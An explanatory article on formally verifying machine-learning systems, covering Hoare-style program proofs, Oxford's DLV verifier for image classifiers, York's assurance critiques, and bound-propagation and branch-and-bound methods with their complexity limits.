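# Proving machine-learning systems correct: software verification methods at York and Oxford

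## What a correctness proof is, and why learned systems resist one

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody has tried. The practice was developed for ordinary software, which people write line by line. Aircraft makers were using it on flight software under an international standard when *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) surveyed the field. To make machine-learned software, a developer instead collects examples and runs a training procedure on them, which produces a function whose details no person chose. Since about 2017, researchers at the universities of Oxford and York have tried to prove properties of such functions, and have built substitutes where they could not get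 a proof.

At Oxford, much of this work comes from Marta Kwiatkowska's group in the Department of Computer Science. Her talk *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) covers methods ranging from exhaustive search around a single image to estimates of the probability of failure. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) is an early survey of the whole subject by Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson at York and Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. York also ran the Assuring Autonomy International Programme with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and the programme funded and published guidance by outsiders. Both universities do formal verification, and many of the results are joint work with other universities and firms.

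### Proving a three-line program

McCarthy (1989) recalled in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct long before the subject had a name. Robert Floyd gave their method a general form in 1967. Two years later, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare applied Floyd's treatment to program text instead of flowcharts and reduced it to a few rules. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, then the postcondition R is true when Q finishes.

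For example, a program might find the larger of two whole numbers, x and y, and store it under the name m. The sign := means "store the value on the right under the name on the left".

```
if x ≥ y
then m := x
else m := y
```

The precondition is only that x and y are whole numbers. The postcondition is that m ≥ x, m ≥ y, and m equals x or y. Without the last clause, a program that always stored some huge number in m could pass.

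The proof runs backwards from the end. By Hoare's axiom of assignment, whatever is to be true of m after the step m := x must already be true of x before it. So on the "then" branch, write x wherever the postcondition has m: x ≥ x, x ≥ y, and x equals x or y. Two of those are true of any numbers at all. What remains is x ≥ y, and the computer takes this branch only when x ≥ y. On the "else" branch the same substitution leaves y ≥ x, and the computer gets there only when x ≥ y is false, so y is the larger. There is no other branch. The postcondition therefore holds for every pair of whole numbers. (The 1969 paper has no rule for "if". The one used here, which has since become standard, is to prove each branch separately and to count the outcome of the test among the assumptions.)

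Proving a loop correct takes a further idea, which Hoare illustrates with a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0. As long as y ≤ r, the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Nobody can trace the loop through every possible number of turns, so the proof relies on a statement that stays true after each turn, which programmers now call an invariant. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, and it stays true because each turn moves one y from r into the product. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. The formal proof takes twelve lines. It does not show that the loop stops, because the notation covers the result only if the program finishes, a limit Hoare acknowledges in general terms. If y is 0, the theorem is still true even though the loop runs for ever,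 subtracting 0 each time.

Programmers of the time relied on testing instead. Hoare described them trying a program on particular cases, fixing what went wrong, and believing after a reasonable variety of successes that it would always work. This often took more than half the time spent on a project. For the three-line program, with x and y stored in 32 bits each, there are about 18 billion billion pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Testing a sample is less reassuring for software than elsewhere in engineering. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) compares it with test-driving a car. An experienced motorist can judge from a short drive how the car will manage a steep hill, but if cars were like software, one that drove perfectly might still blow up when exactly 26 leaves lay beneath it.

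Proofs of real programs are far too long to write and check by hand, so researchers build verifiers, programs that do the proving. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an input on which the property fails. Rice's theorem, a classical result about the limits of computation, rules out a fully automatic tool that decides correctness for all programs. As Urban and Miné explain, every tool therefore needs human help, handles only some programs, or is incomplete, but researchers insist on keeping soundness. Astrée, an analyser for aircraft code, is sound and incomplete. It checks programs of a few million lines for errors such as overflow and invalid memory access, and occasionally reports an error that isn't there.

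### What a proof is about

The proof above concerns whole numbers and a piece of text, and involves no computer. Hoare acknowledged that his method proves a program correct provided that the compiler and hardware obey the axioms used in the proof. Even if the compiler and hardware were proved correct too, he expected "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

The philosopher Fetzer (1988) turned that proviso into an objection in *Program verification*. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, about which people can prove things, while a program in a machine is part of a physical causal process, about which they can learn only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) replied angrily in the same magazine. In *Editorial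 Process Verification*, they accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers in the field had never promised certainty about hardware. In his answer, printed beneath their letter, Fetzer pointed to Hoare as someone who had. He also put his thesis more modestly, saying that verification cannot guarantee how a program will perform, so nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can.

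The logician Jon Barwise thought that both camps kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. His *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* argues that Fetzer's limits are real but are shared by all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about equations, and trusts the bridge because the equations have fitted other bridges. Models of computers fit better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. Paulson adds that the objection only counts against people who think a proof makes testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein how the team behind seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still tests it. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct and the configurations it leaves out. They also measure timing and check that the kernel's interface is the one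 they meant to specify.

That last check points to another gap, between the specification and what people want. Barwise separates the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which has to do a job in the world among users who behave unexpectedly. He observes that in many of the bugs in released software, the program correctly does what its designers specified, but in a situation they never thought of. He writes that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and surroundings. This gap is much wider for a learned system than for other software, although the gap Fetzer describes, between the program and the hardware, is no wider.

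### Weights in place of code

A neural network computes a function in layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights from data.

Bollig's Paris lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), describe a network that does the same job as the three-line program. Its three units compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the output is the sum of the first two minus the third. Since ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) equals y whatever its sign, the output is ReLU(x − y) + y, which is x when x is larger and y otherwise. This argument proves the network correct, and it is short because a person chose the weights with a reason in mind.

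Bollig then keeps the layout, with its thirteen adjustable numbers, but puts in weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, which look much more like the product of training. This second network gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Anyone who tested only those pairs would think it approximated the maximum well, with an error of about 0.2 at worst. But for 100 and 0 it gives 107.9. One unit that was active for all three test pairs becomes inactive once y drops below roughly an eleventh of x, and nobody could have predicted this from the three test results.

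Verification works well in this case. The second network violates the original postcondition, because for inputs 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049, which is neither number. It does satisfy a looser specification: for all x and y between 0 and 100, fractions included, the output lies within 8 of the larger input. Only two of the units ever switch on or off in that range, which leaves three combinations to consider. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, and its worst error is at a corner of the region where the formula applies. Checking a handful of corners therefore proves the specification for infinitely many inputs. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because a network of this kind has no loops. Bollig shows that properties combining sums, comparisons and "for all" are decidable for ReLU networks. Size is a serious difficulty, since the number of possible combinations can double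 with every added unit, but it is harder to know where the specification should come from.

A trained network has a counterpart to each part of an ordinary program, but each is harder to use in a proof. Weights take the place of the code; both of Bollig's networks run exactly the same code and differ only in their weights. Examples take the place of the specification. The training procedure never receives a postcondition, only inputs paired with right answers, and it adjusts the weights until the outputs come close. Kwiatkowska notes that a program's corner cases are missed conditions, while a learned system's are unseen examples. One of her slides shows pictures of a red traffic light that a network labels green after a change to one pixel, in one case with 95% confidence. A programmer who forgot about division by zero can add a line to handle it, but the developer of a network must find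 more examples and train again. Retraining can change every weight, so anything proved about the old network no longer applies.

York's published guidance makes an argument out of this contrast. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, wrote it at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and a longer version appeared as part of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. Formal methods, they argue, rest on two premises that fail for machine learning:

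- *Design fixes behaviour.* Engineers can determine what a traditional system will do by the way they design and build it. The design of a learning system determines how it learns, and leaves open what it will learn.
- *Source code reveals behaviour.* An analyst can work out what a traditional program does by reading it, as Hoare claimed in his opening sentence. The source code of a learned system does not contain what the system took from its data.

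The failure of the source-code premise is easier to repair. Once training stops, the weights are a fixed text, though a long and hard-to-read one, and together with the code they determine every output. The argument about corners above used only the code and weights. The failure of the design premise is more fundamental, because proofs of programs rely on the programmer's reasons. The division program has a neat invariant because its author knew why it would work, and Hoare expected a proof to help explain both what an algorithm does and why it works. Nobody had a reason for choosing the weight 0.33, so a verifier has to work through the arithmetic without one. This is a large part of why size makes verification so much harder here than in ordinary software.

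Khlaaf and Ryan concluded that the old techniques could not be applied without changes, and that research on new ones was just beginning. The research is no longer at such an early stage. Bollig's notes, which grew out of a master's-level course, go on to cover recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models.

### Four claims that a proof might support

"This AI system has been verified" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for another.

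The claim may be that the *training code is correct*. Classical methods work here much as they always did. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug-finder over the C code of YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in images. It found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training routines, and careless memory handling that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. Bloomfield and colleagues report that others have written a learning system inside a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, and proved the implementation free of errors. Such a proof establishes that the code carries out its training procedure faithfully, but a network trained by that code on mislabelled road signs will still get road signs wrong.

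A different claim is that a *trained network has a property*. To prove it, someone freezes the weights, specifies the property over a range of inputs, and runs a verifier. The result can be a full theorem, like the bound of 8 above, but it applies only to those weights, that property and that range of inputs.

Most buyers of a system would rather know that it will do well on new data. Ashmore and colleagues call showing this the central challenge of verifying a learned model. The usual evidence is statistical. Developers hold back part of the data during training and measure the error on it afterwards. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) gives two reasons why a good test score may not predict performance in use. A deployed system may meet data far outside the range of the test set, and if it goes on learning, both its behaviour and the data that reach it can change. Any guarantee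 therefore has to assume something about where future inputs will come from, which reasoning about the weights cannot establish.

The last claim is that the *whole system is safe*, such as a car that contains a network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant features of the environment. If the model allows for anything that might happen, the verifier will produce too many false alarms. This is another instance of Barwise's problem. It is also why York's best-known method, AMLAS, builds a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than aiming at a single theorem.

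These claims do not imply one another. A car can be safe even if its network makes mistakes, as long as another part catches them in time, and it can be dangerous even if its network has a proved property.

### The missing specification

Kwiatkowska's definition of an image classifier shows why a full proof of correctness fails. It starts from an ideal function F, which represents human perception and gives every image its correct label. The network f approximates F from a finite set of labelled examples. The network would be correct if f(x) = F(x) for every image x. But nobody has written F down. It is "what a human would say", and humans disagree about a blurred photograph, so a verifier has no definition of F to check f against.

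More work on the formula may not help. Bollig remarks that if people could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, they would probably not need the network. Seshia and colleagues raise the same problem for a module that distinguishes pedestrians from other objects, and suspect that a specification may be impossible for some tasks of this kind.

Some learned systems have a specification they can be checked against. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It already existed as conventional software, built around a large table from sensor readings to advice, so researchers who trained networks for the same job could use its requirements. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, could check the networks against those requirements, written as constraints. Bloomfield and colleagues found this promising but noted that it requires an existing well-defined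 system without machine learning, or at least a specification of one. They thought that some of the route-planning in a self-driving car might qualify, but that its perception, through cameras and laser scanners, would not. People mostly use machine learning for tasks that nobody can program by hand, and proof is harder for those tasks.

There are two ways around the missing formula. Seshia and colleagues would specify the vehicle instead of the network, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That requirement is easy to write down, but proving it again requires a model of the environment, with all the problems described above.

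The alternative is to settle for a property of the network that doesn't mention F. The usual choice is local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. A verifier can check this without a definition of a stop sign, because the property only requires that the label not change when the picture changes slightly. Khlaaf and Ryan objected that nobody can list in advance all the images around which the label should stay the same, so they could not see which safety claim such a proof would support. Most of the early research, including Oxford's, nonetheless focused on local robustness.

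## Oxford's 2017 verifier: checking every small change to one image

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and two colleagues (2016), all then at Oxford, describe an early verifier that checks local robustness in place of the missing specification. They presented the tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), at a conference in 2017. DLV searches the region around one image for a picture that the network labels differently.

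Researchers call such a counterexample an adversarial example. They had known for some years that even very accurate networks have them. One network in the Oxford experiments classified four photographs of cars correctly, but after slight changes that DLV had found, it labelled them a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse.

### Safety at a point

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. The user of DLV picks an image x, a way of measuring the distance between two images, and a maximum distance d. The region, written η, is the set of all images no further than d from x. The network N is safe at x for that region if

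N(y) = N(x) for every image y in η,

where N(y) is the label the network gives to y. This is local robustness, which many papers call pointwise robustness.

Such a definition must require a single label to have the top score on every image in the region, so the order of its words matters. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain this correctly in prose in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, but their formula begins "for every input there is a label". Any network satisfies that, since some label always has the top score.

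A network that labelled every picture "stop sign" would be safe at every point, so the check is useful only for an image that the network already classifies correctly. Human judgement is still needed to choose the region. Huang and colleagues assume that a human observer would put everything in the region in the same class as x. DLV cannot check this assumption, so the user has to make sure it holds.

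The user also supplies a family of manipulations, which are operations that turn one image into another and ought to leave the label alone. The paper suggests scratches, bad camera angles and weather. The manipulations in the experiments are much plainer: DLV adds a fixed amount to some of the numbers, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest as they were. (Researchers at York later used fog and blur.)

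### Ladders and layers

The region contains a finite number of images because digital pictures have only 256 levels per pixel and colour. DLV explores it by applying one manipulation to x, another to the result, and so on until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call such a chain a ladder. Since there is a choice of manipulations at every step, the ladders form a tree with x at its root. DLV reports the network safe if no step in the tree changes the label, provided that the tree includes every choice at every step and that the steps together cover the region.

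A finite region can still contain far too many images to check one by one. If each of the 784 pixels may go up one grey level, down one, or stay the same, there are 3^784 images, about 10^374, all practically indistinguishable to the eye. Letting only ten pixels change gives 3^10 = 59,049 images, which a laptop can check.

DLV therefore changes only some of the numbers. It picks the ones furthest from the average, assuming that these carry the most explicit information and are most likely to change the label. It then divides them into small groups called features. A feature is meant to correspond to something like the red frame of a street sign, though in the image experiments it was any five numbers that the tool had grouped together. If features act independently, DLV can examine them one at a time. For 150 numbers that can each increase, decrease or stay the same, splitting them into 30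 groups of five reduces the number of combinations from more than 10^71 to 30 × 243 = 7,290.

The saving holds only if the features are independent. Two changes that are harmless separately may still change the label together, and to rule that out DLV would have to try the features in combination. Each extra group of five then makes the search 243 times longer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that verification is exponential in the number of features, with "prohibitive complexity for larger images". Later hardness results suggest that no method can avoid such growth in the worst case.

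The search need not start from the pixels. It can start in a hidden layer, one of the layers between the input and the output, and work towards the output. Huang and colleagues chose this design because networks are thought to discard irrelevant variation as they go, so that the classes are easier to tell apart in the deeper layers. An SMT solver called Z3 does the work between layers. (An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.) The procedure runs as follows:

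1. DLV climbs the ladders in the current layer. For each point it reaches, Z3 looks for an input image that would produce those hidden values. If there is none, DLV drops the point.
2. If there is such an image, the network labels it. A label that differs from that of x makes the image a counterexample, and DLV stops.
3. If no label changes, DLV reports the network safe for this layer and sets up a region in the next one. It enlarges the new region until Z3 confirms that it covers the old one.
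4. Z3 also helps to choose the new steps, so that a series of them can reproduce each step in the previous layer. DLV then searches again, until it finds a counterexample or reaches the output.

Z3 never has to handle the whole network as a single set of constraints, whereas Reluplex does. Huang and colleagues saw this as their main advantage in scale. Reluplex had been demonstrated on networks with 300 ReLUs, and they reported 630,016 in their own network for handwritten digits.

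### What the theorems assume

The paper's first theorem is that if every image in the region has the same label, no ladder will find a change. A user needs the converse, that if no ladder finds a change, every image in the region has the same label. Huang and colleagues prove this harder direction on the assumption that the manipulations are minimal. A step is minimal if no point partway along it has a label different from the labels at both ends, so DLV only has to check the ends. For whole grey levels the assumption is harmless, because there is no level between 117 and 118.

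A further theorem shows that if a series of steps in one layer can exactly reproduce each step in the layer before, then a verdict of "safe" in the deeper layer implies the same verdict in the earlier one.

Huang and colleagues describe their method as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal. They treat it as a search for misclassifications, which is complete when it misses none. For a verifier, the two terms are swapped. A search that misses a counterexample declares a false property proved, which makes the verifier unsound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements DLV in simplified form, therefore describes the original as always complete, but sound only when the search tree is minimal.

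The paper's smallest experiment shows how much the result can depend on step size. Huang and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 points to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, with more than 99% accuracy. They then used DLV to check the square extending 1 unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). With steps of 1, there were nine points to check: the centre, the four corners and the middles of the four sides. All nine had the same label, so DLV reported the network safe at the input layer. This was wrong, because the boundary between the classes runs through the square. DLV found a point with the other label only because it went on to check the first hidden layer, where the steps were finer.

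Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and that for a large network even deciding whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable. In the hidden layers, where values are not whole grey levels, a small step may still skip over a change in classification. They had hoped to solve this by refining the steps from layer to layer, but doing so exactly made the steps so small that the search took too long. They settled for a looser condition, under which the new steps only have to come within a set tolerance of the old ones. In the image experiments the tolerance was 1, the same size as the starting step. The theorem that connects the layers is about the exact condition, not the looser one.

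A follow-up from Oxford, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), gives a better answer by relying on Lipschitz continuity, which means that there is a fixed limit on how fast the network's output can change as the input moves. DLV had no such limit to use. In the lecture slides *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Huang works out how fine a grid of test points must be. If no label's score can change by more than 5 per unit of distance, and the winning label leads by 0.2 at some grid point, the lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit, so every image closer than 0.02 to that point has the same label. If such neighbourhoods cover the region, checking the grid proves the property for all of it.

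### What DLV found

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using image networks that were large for verification at the time. For ImageNet they used VGG16, a well-known network with 138 million weights. In each case the starting step was 1 and the features were groups of five.

| Pictures | Search began in | Values DLV could move | Time to a counterexample | Reported safe |
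|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | first hidden layer | 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes | some digits, with at most 40 values |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | first hidden layer | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes | one photograph, at lower settings |
| German traffic signs | first hidden layer | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes | none |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | second hidden layer | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not given | one street sign |

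For most of the digits, DLV could change the label by altering fewer than 100 hidden values, and for some fewer than 30. When Huang and colleagues capped the number at 40, DLV checked every remaining layer for some digits and found the network safe in each. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, they raised the cap from 25 to 145 in steps of 20. The label stayed the same until the last picture, which the network classified as a truck. Many of the altered photographs in this set looked different from the originals, but a person would still have recognised what was in them.

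DLV found only counterexamples for the traffic signs. In about 20 minutes it found an altered stop sign that the network classified as a speed limit of 30 with 79% confidence. In seconds it altered a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as 30 with 99% confidence. For these signs, DLV used random sampling to try the features in many different orders. This method is guaranteed to converge only with infinite sampling, so finding no counterexample would not have proved that none existed.

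Huang and colleagues show two street signs from ImageNet. Changing 6,346 values, or 0.2% of the layer, made the network label one of them a birdhouse. DLV reported the other safe when 20,000 values could change. This is the most impressive verdict in the paper, but it is also the weakest as a proof. The number of ways to move 20,000 values up, down or not at all has more than 9,500 digits, so DLV cannot have checked them all. Checking the values in separate groups of five takes only 972,000 cases, but the verdict then relies on the groups being independent. It also leaves out more than 99% of the layer. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this omission, pointing out that DLV assumes only some of the neurons matter for a given input and that an attacker can manipulate one of the others.

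The counterexamples don't depend on any of these assumptions, because anyone can feed the altered stop sign to the network and read the label. DLV was therefore much better established as a way of finding faults than as a way of proving their absence, and it had strong competition even at finding faults. On 500 random digits, it found a counterexample for 52% when it could change 75 values, 79% with 150 and 98% with 450. JSMA, an attack that uses the network's derivatives and offers no guarantees, succeeded on 92% or 99% depending on its settings, with smaller changes on average. The two methods searched different sets of images, so these results don't contradict each other, but a digit for which DLV found no counterexample with 75 values may well have had one nearby. Huang's slides later reported that DLV took about three minutes per digit, compared with four seconds for the game-based tool,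 which also needed to alter only half as many pixels.

### York's objections

In their guidance for York, Khlaaf and Ryan name DLV and Reluplex among the techniques for proving local robustness, and raise three objections to all of them. They object that future inputs are impossible to list, that meaningful regions and manipulations are difficult to define, and that the regions in use are arbitrary and conservative.

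Bloomfield and colleagues support the point about meaningful regions with research on image quality. Mathematical distance is a poor measure of what people see, because pictures at the same distance from an original can look very different. For example, if black is 0 and white is 1, brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8 but leaves the digit the same. Turning seven black pixels white moves it about 2.6, yet could close the gap in a 5 and make it a 6. A region that includes the first change therefore also includes the second, and shrinking the region enough to exclude the second excludes the first as well.

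This problem is worse in hidden layers. The Oxford paper assumes that a human observer would regard all the hidden values in the region as close enough to deserve the same label, but people can judge only the pictures that DLV maps back from those values.

The charge of arbitrariness is fair to these experiments, because all four image networks had a starting step of 1 in a hidden layer and the paper does not connect that number with any camera, scratch or change in the weather. The charge is less convincing against local robustness in general. If a manufacturer knows that a camera's readings are off by at most two grey levels, a region of two grey levels around each pixel covers that error, and a proof for the region would be useful to an engineer. Khlaaf and Ryan use "conservative" to mean that the regions are small. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a proof about imperceptible changes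 only helps against an attacker who has to keep the changes imperceptible, which a vandal who covers the stop sign does not.

The Oxford paper, which came first, already contains a reply to the objection about future inputs. The usual statistical aim is to estimate how often a network goes wrong over a whole distribution of images. Huang and colleagues write that they are instead interested in "the safety of an *individual decision*". Their claim is about only one image, so it doesn't require a list of future inputs.

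This answers the charge of overclaiming, but it gives a car maker little to use. A camera on the road will almost never record the exact picture that DLV checked. To protect individual decisions in traffic, the car would have to run the verifier on each new frame, and DLV needed minutes to check an image of a digit. Even an instant proof would show only that similar frames get the same label, which might be wrong. Khlaaf and Ryan are right that a set of such proofs does not amount to a safety claim about a vehicle, at least without a further argument that the checked pictures represent those the car's camera will record.

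They are less convincing when they treat local robustness only as something to prove. A failed check produces a specific picture that the network gets wrong and a person would not, and we can recognise that as a fault without knowing what inputs the network will receive. Huang and colleagues suggest showing these pictures to human testers or using them to train the network further.

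## Later verifiers: bounding a network's output instead of searching

DLV searched a finite set of pictures for one with the wrong label, and its verdict of "safe" depended on taking small enough steps. Most later verifiers instead calculate limits on the output that hold for every input in a region, including fractional ones, and compare those limits with the property. If a verifier shows that y cannot exceed 0.25 anywhere in the region, it has also proved that y cannot exceed 0.3, without running the network on any input.

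A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how this works and where it goes wrong:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the property to prove is that y is at most 0.3. This is true because only one of the two units can be positive at a time, so y is the gap between the inputs, which is never more than 0.2. A verifier has to prove the property from the weights, using a method that also works when nobody can tell what the network computes.

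### Intervals and lines

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number with a range. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and largest at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. ReLU turns that range into 0 to 0.2. The same calculation gives 0 to 0.2 for h2, so y lies between 0 and 0.4. These bounds are correct, but 0.4 is more than 0.3, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample and must return "unknown".

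The limit is too high because it combines two situations that cannot occur together. The unit h1 reaches 0.2 only at the inputs (0.6, 0.4), and h2 reaches 0.2 only at (0.4, 0.6). Using separate ranges for h1 and h2 loses the information that both units depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds keep that record. The verifier bounds each unit's output from above with a straight line instead of a range. If the input z of a ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the ReLU never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1, which touches it at both ends. So h1 is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1, and h2 is at most 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.1. When the verifier adds these bounds, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.2, which is the exact maximum and proves the property.

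Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, but the slope affects how tight the bound on the output is. With slope 1 for h1 and slope 0 for h2, the verifier can prove only that y ≥ x1 − x2, which could be −0.2. With equal slopes, it can prove that y ≥ 0, which is exact. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts them step by step to make the bound as tight as it can.

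Linear bounds take more time and memory than intervals, because the verifier has to carry a table of coefficients back through every layer, but their extra precision matters more as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals at some of the hidden layers to reduce communication when splitting the work between two graphics processors. In a two-layer network for handwritten digits, the limits barely changed. With four layers they shifted by up to 5.6, and with six by nearly 800. The limits were still sound, but limits that loose can't show which of the ten digits has the highest score.

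Even linear bounds leave slack. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the example network outputs 0, but the upper bound is 0.2. This does not matter here, because the property concerns only the maximum. In a deeper network, the slack carries over to the next layer, which adds more.

### Branch and bound

A verifier that uses only intervals can still prove the property if it divides the region. Where x1 ≥ x2, the input to h2 is never positive, so h2 is 0 and y equals h1, which is at most 0.2. Where x1 < x2, h1 is 0 and y is again at most 0.2. These two cases cover the square, so y never exceeds 0.2.

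Splitting the range of one input in half also works, though only just. If x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.5, then x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.1, so h1 is at most 0.1, h2 is at most 0.2 and y is at most 0.3. The other half of the range gives the same bound on y.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region and stops if the bounds decide whether the property holds. Otherwise it splits the region, bounds each part, and keeps splitting only the parts where the property is still undecided. It also runs the network on likely counterexamples. If the property had been that y is at most 0.19, the input (0.6, 0.4) would have refuted it, so no amount of splitting could have proved it.

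The number of splits a proof needs depends largely on how close the claimed bound is to the network's true maximum output. Interval arithmetic proves "y is at most 0.45" without splitting, but needs one split to prove "y is at most 0.3". Methods that compute tighter bounds take more computation per branch but need fewer branches, so a designer has to balance the two.

The main danger is the number of branches. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be positive or negative within the region, and each undecided ReLU may have to be split into an "on" case and an "off" case, so n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n combinations. The example has two undecided ReLUs and so up to four combinations, but a single split on which input is larger decided both. Verifiers rely on finding such splits, and on bounds that close a branch before its remaining ReLUs have been decided. The ACAS Xu networks have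 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 10^90, so a verifier that had to visit every combination would never finish.

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), Rudy Bunel, Philip Torr, Pawan Kumar and two colleagues, most of them at Oxford, showed that Reluplex and several rival verifiers, which looked quite different, were all doing branch and bound. The tools differed in how they computed bounds, how they split a region and which part they examined next. Separating these choices let the researchers combine the best of each in a verifier about a hundred times faster than the previous best. A longer version of the paper in 2020 added a rule for choosing which ReLU to split. Splitting ReLUs suits image networks because splitting the inputs works well for five sensor readings but badly for thousands of pixels.

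Their scheme is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the field's annual contest combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The developers of the winner, α,β-CROWN, credit Bunel and colleagues for the branching. Neither plain intervals nor plain linear bounds can represent a condition that links two inputs, such as x1 ≥ x2. The β in the tool's name refers to its way of handling such conditions, which is to attach a multiplier to each one and include it in the calculation of the bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the tool therefore does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every branch, so it can bound thousands of branches at once.

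### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Almost certainly, no method can avoid the 2^n branches in every case. A counterexample is an input to a ReLU network that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues (2017), in the paper that introduced Reluplex, proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor, and nobody knows a method that solves any of them quickly in all cases. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

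Bollig gives a version of the proof that is short enough to follow. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or X3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise, exactly like the clause. For "not X1", put 1 − x1 in place of x1. A network that adds up one such expression per clause outputs the number of true clauses, so asking whether the output can equal the total number of clauses is the same as asking the 3-SAT question.

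The remaining problem is that a network's inputs can be fractions. Bollig solves it by adding a few units that compute ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) for each input r. This sum equals 0.5 only when r is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0.5 excludes all other values. These units are the example network with x2 fixed at 0.5.

So unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, every complete verifier will take more than polynomial time on some networks. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it puts no lower limit on the time needed for a particular network, and a trained network need not resemble an encoded logic puzzle. It also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, which can stay fast by sometimes answering "unknown". Even the encoded puzzles can be solved when they are small. One set in the 2026 competition consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables,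 and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of 100 seconds per network.

The ReLUs make the problem hard. If every unit passes its weighted sum along unchanged, Bollig notes, the question becomes a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For networks that may also use smoother functions, namely sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic relative of ReLU, whether general properties can be decided is equivalent to a question Alfred Tarski raised about the exponential function, whose answer Bollig describes as unknown.

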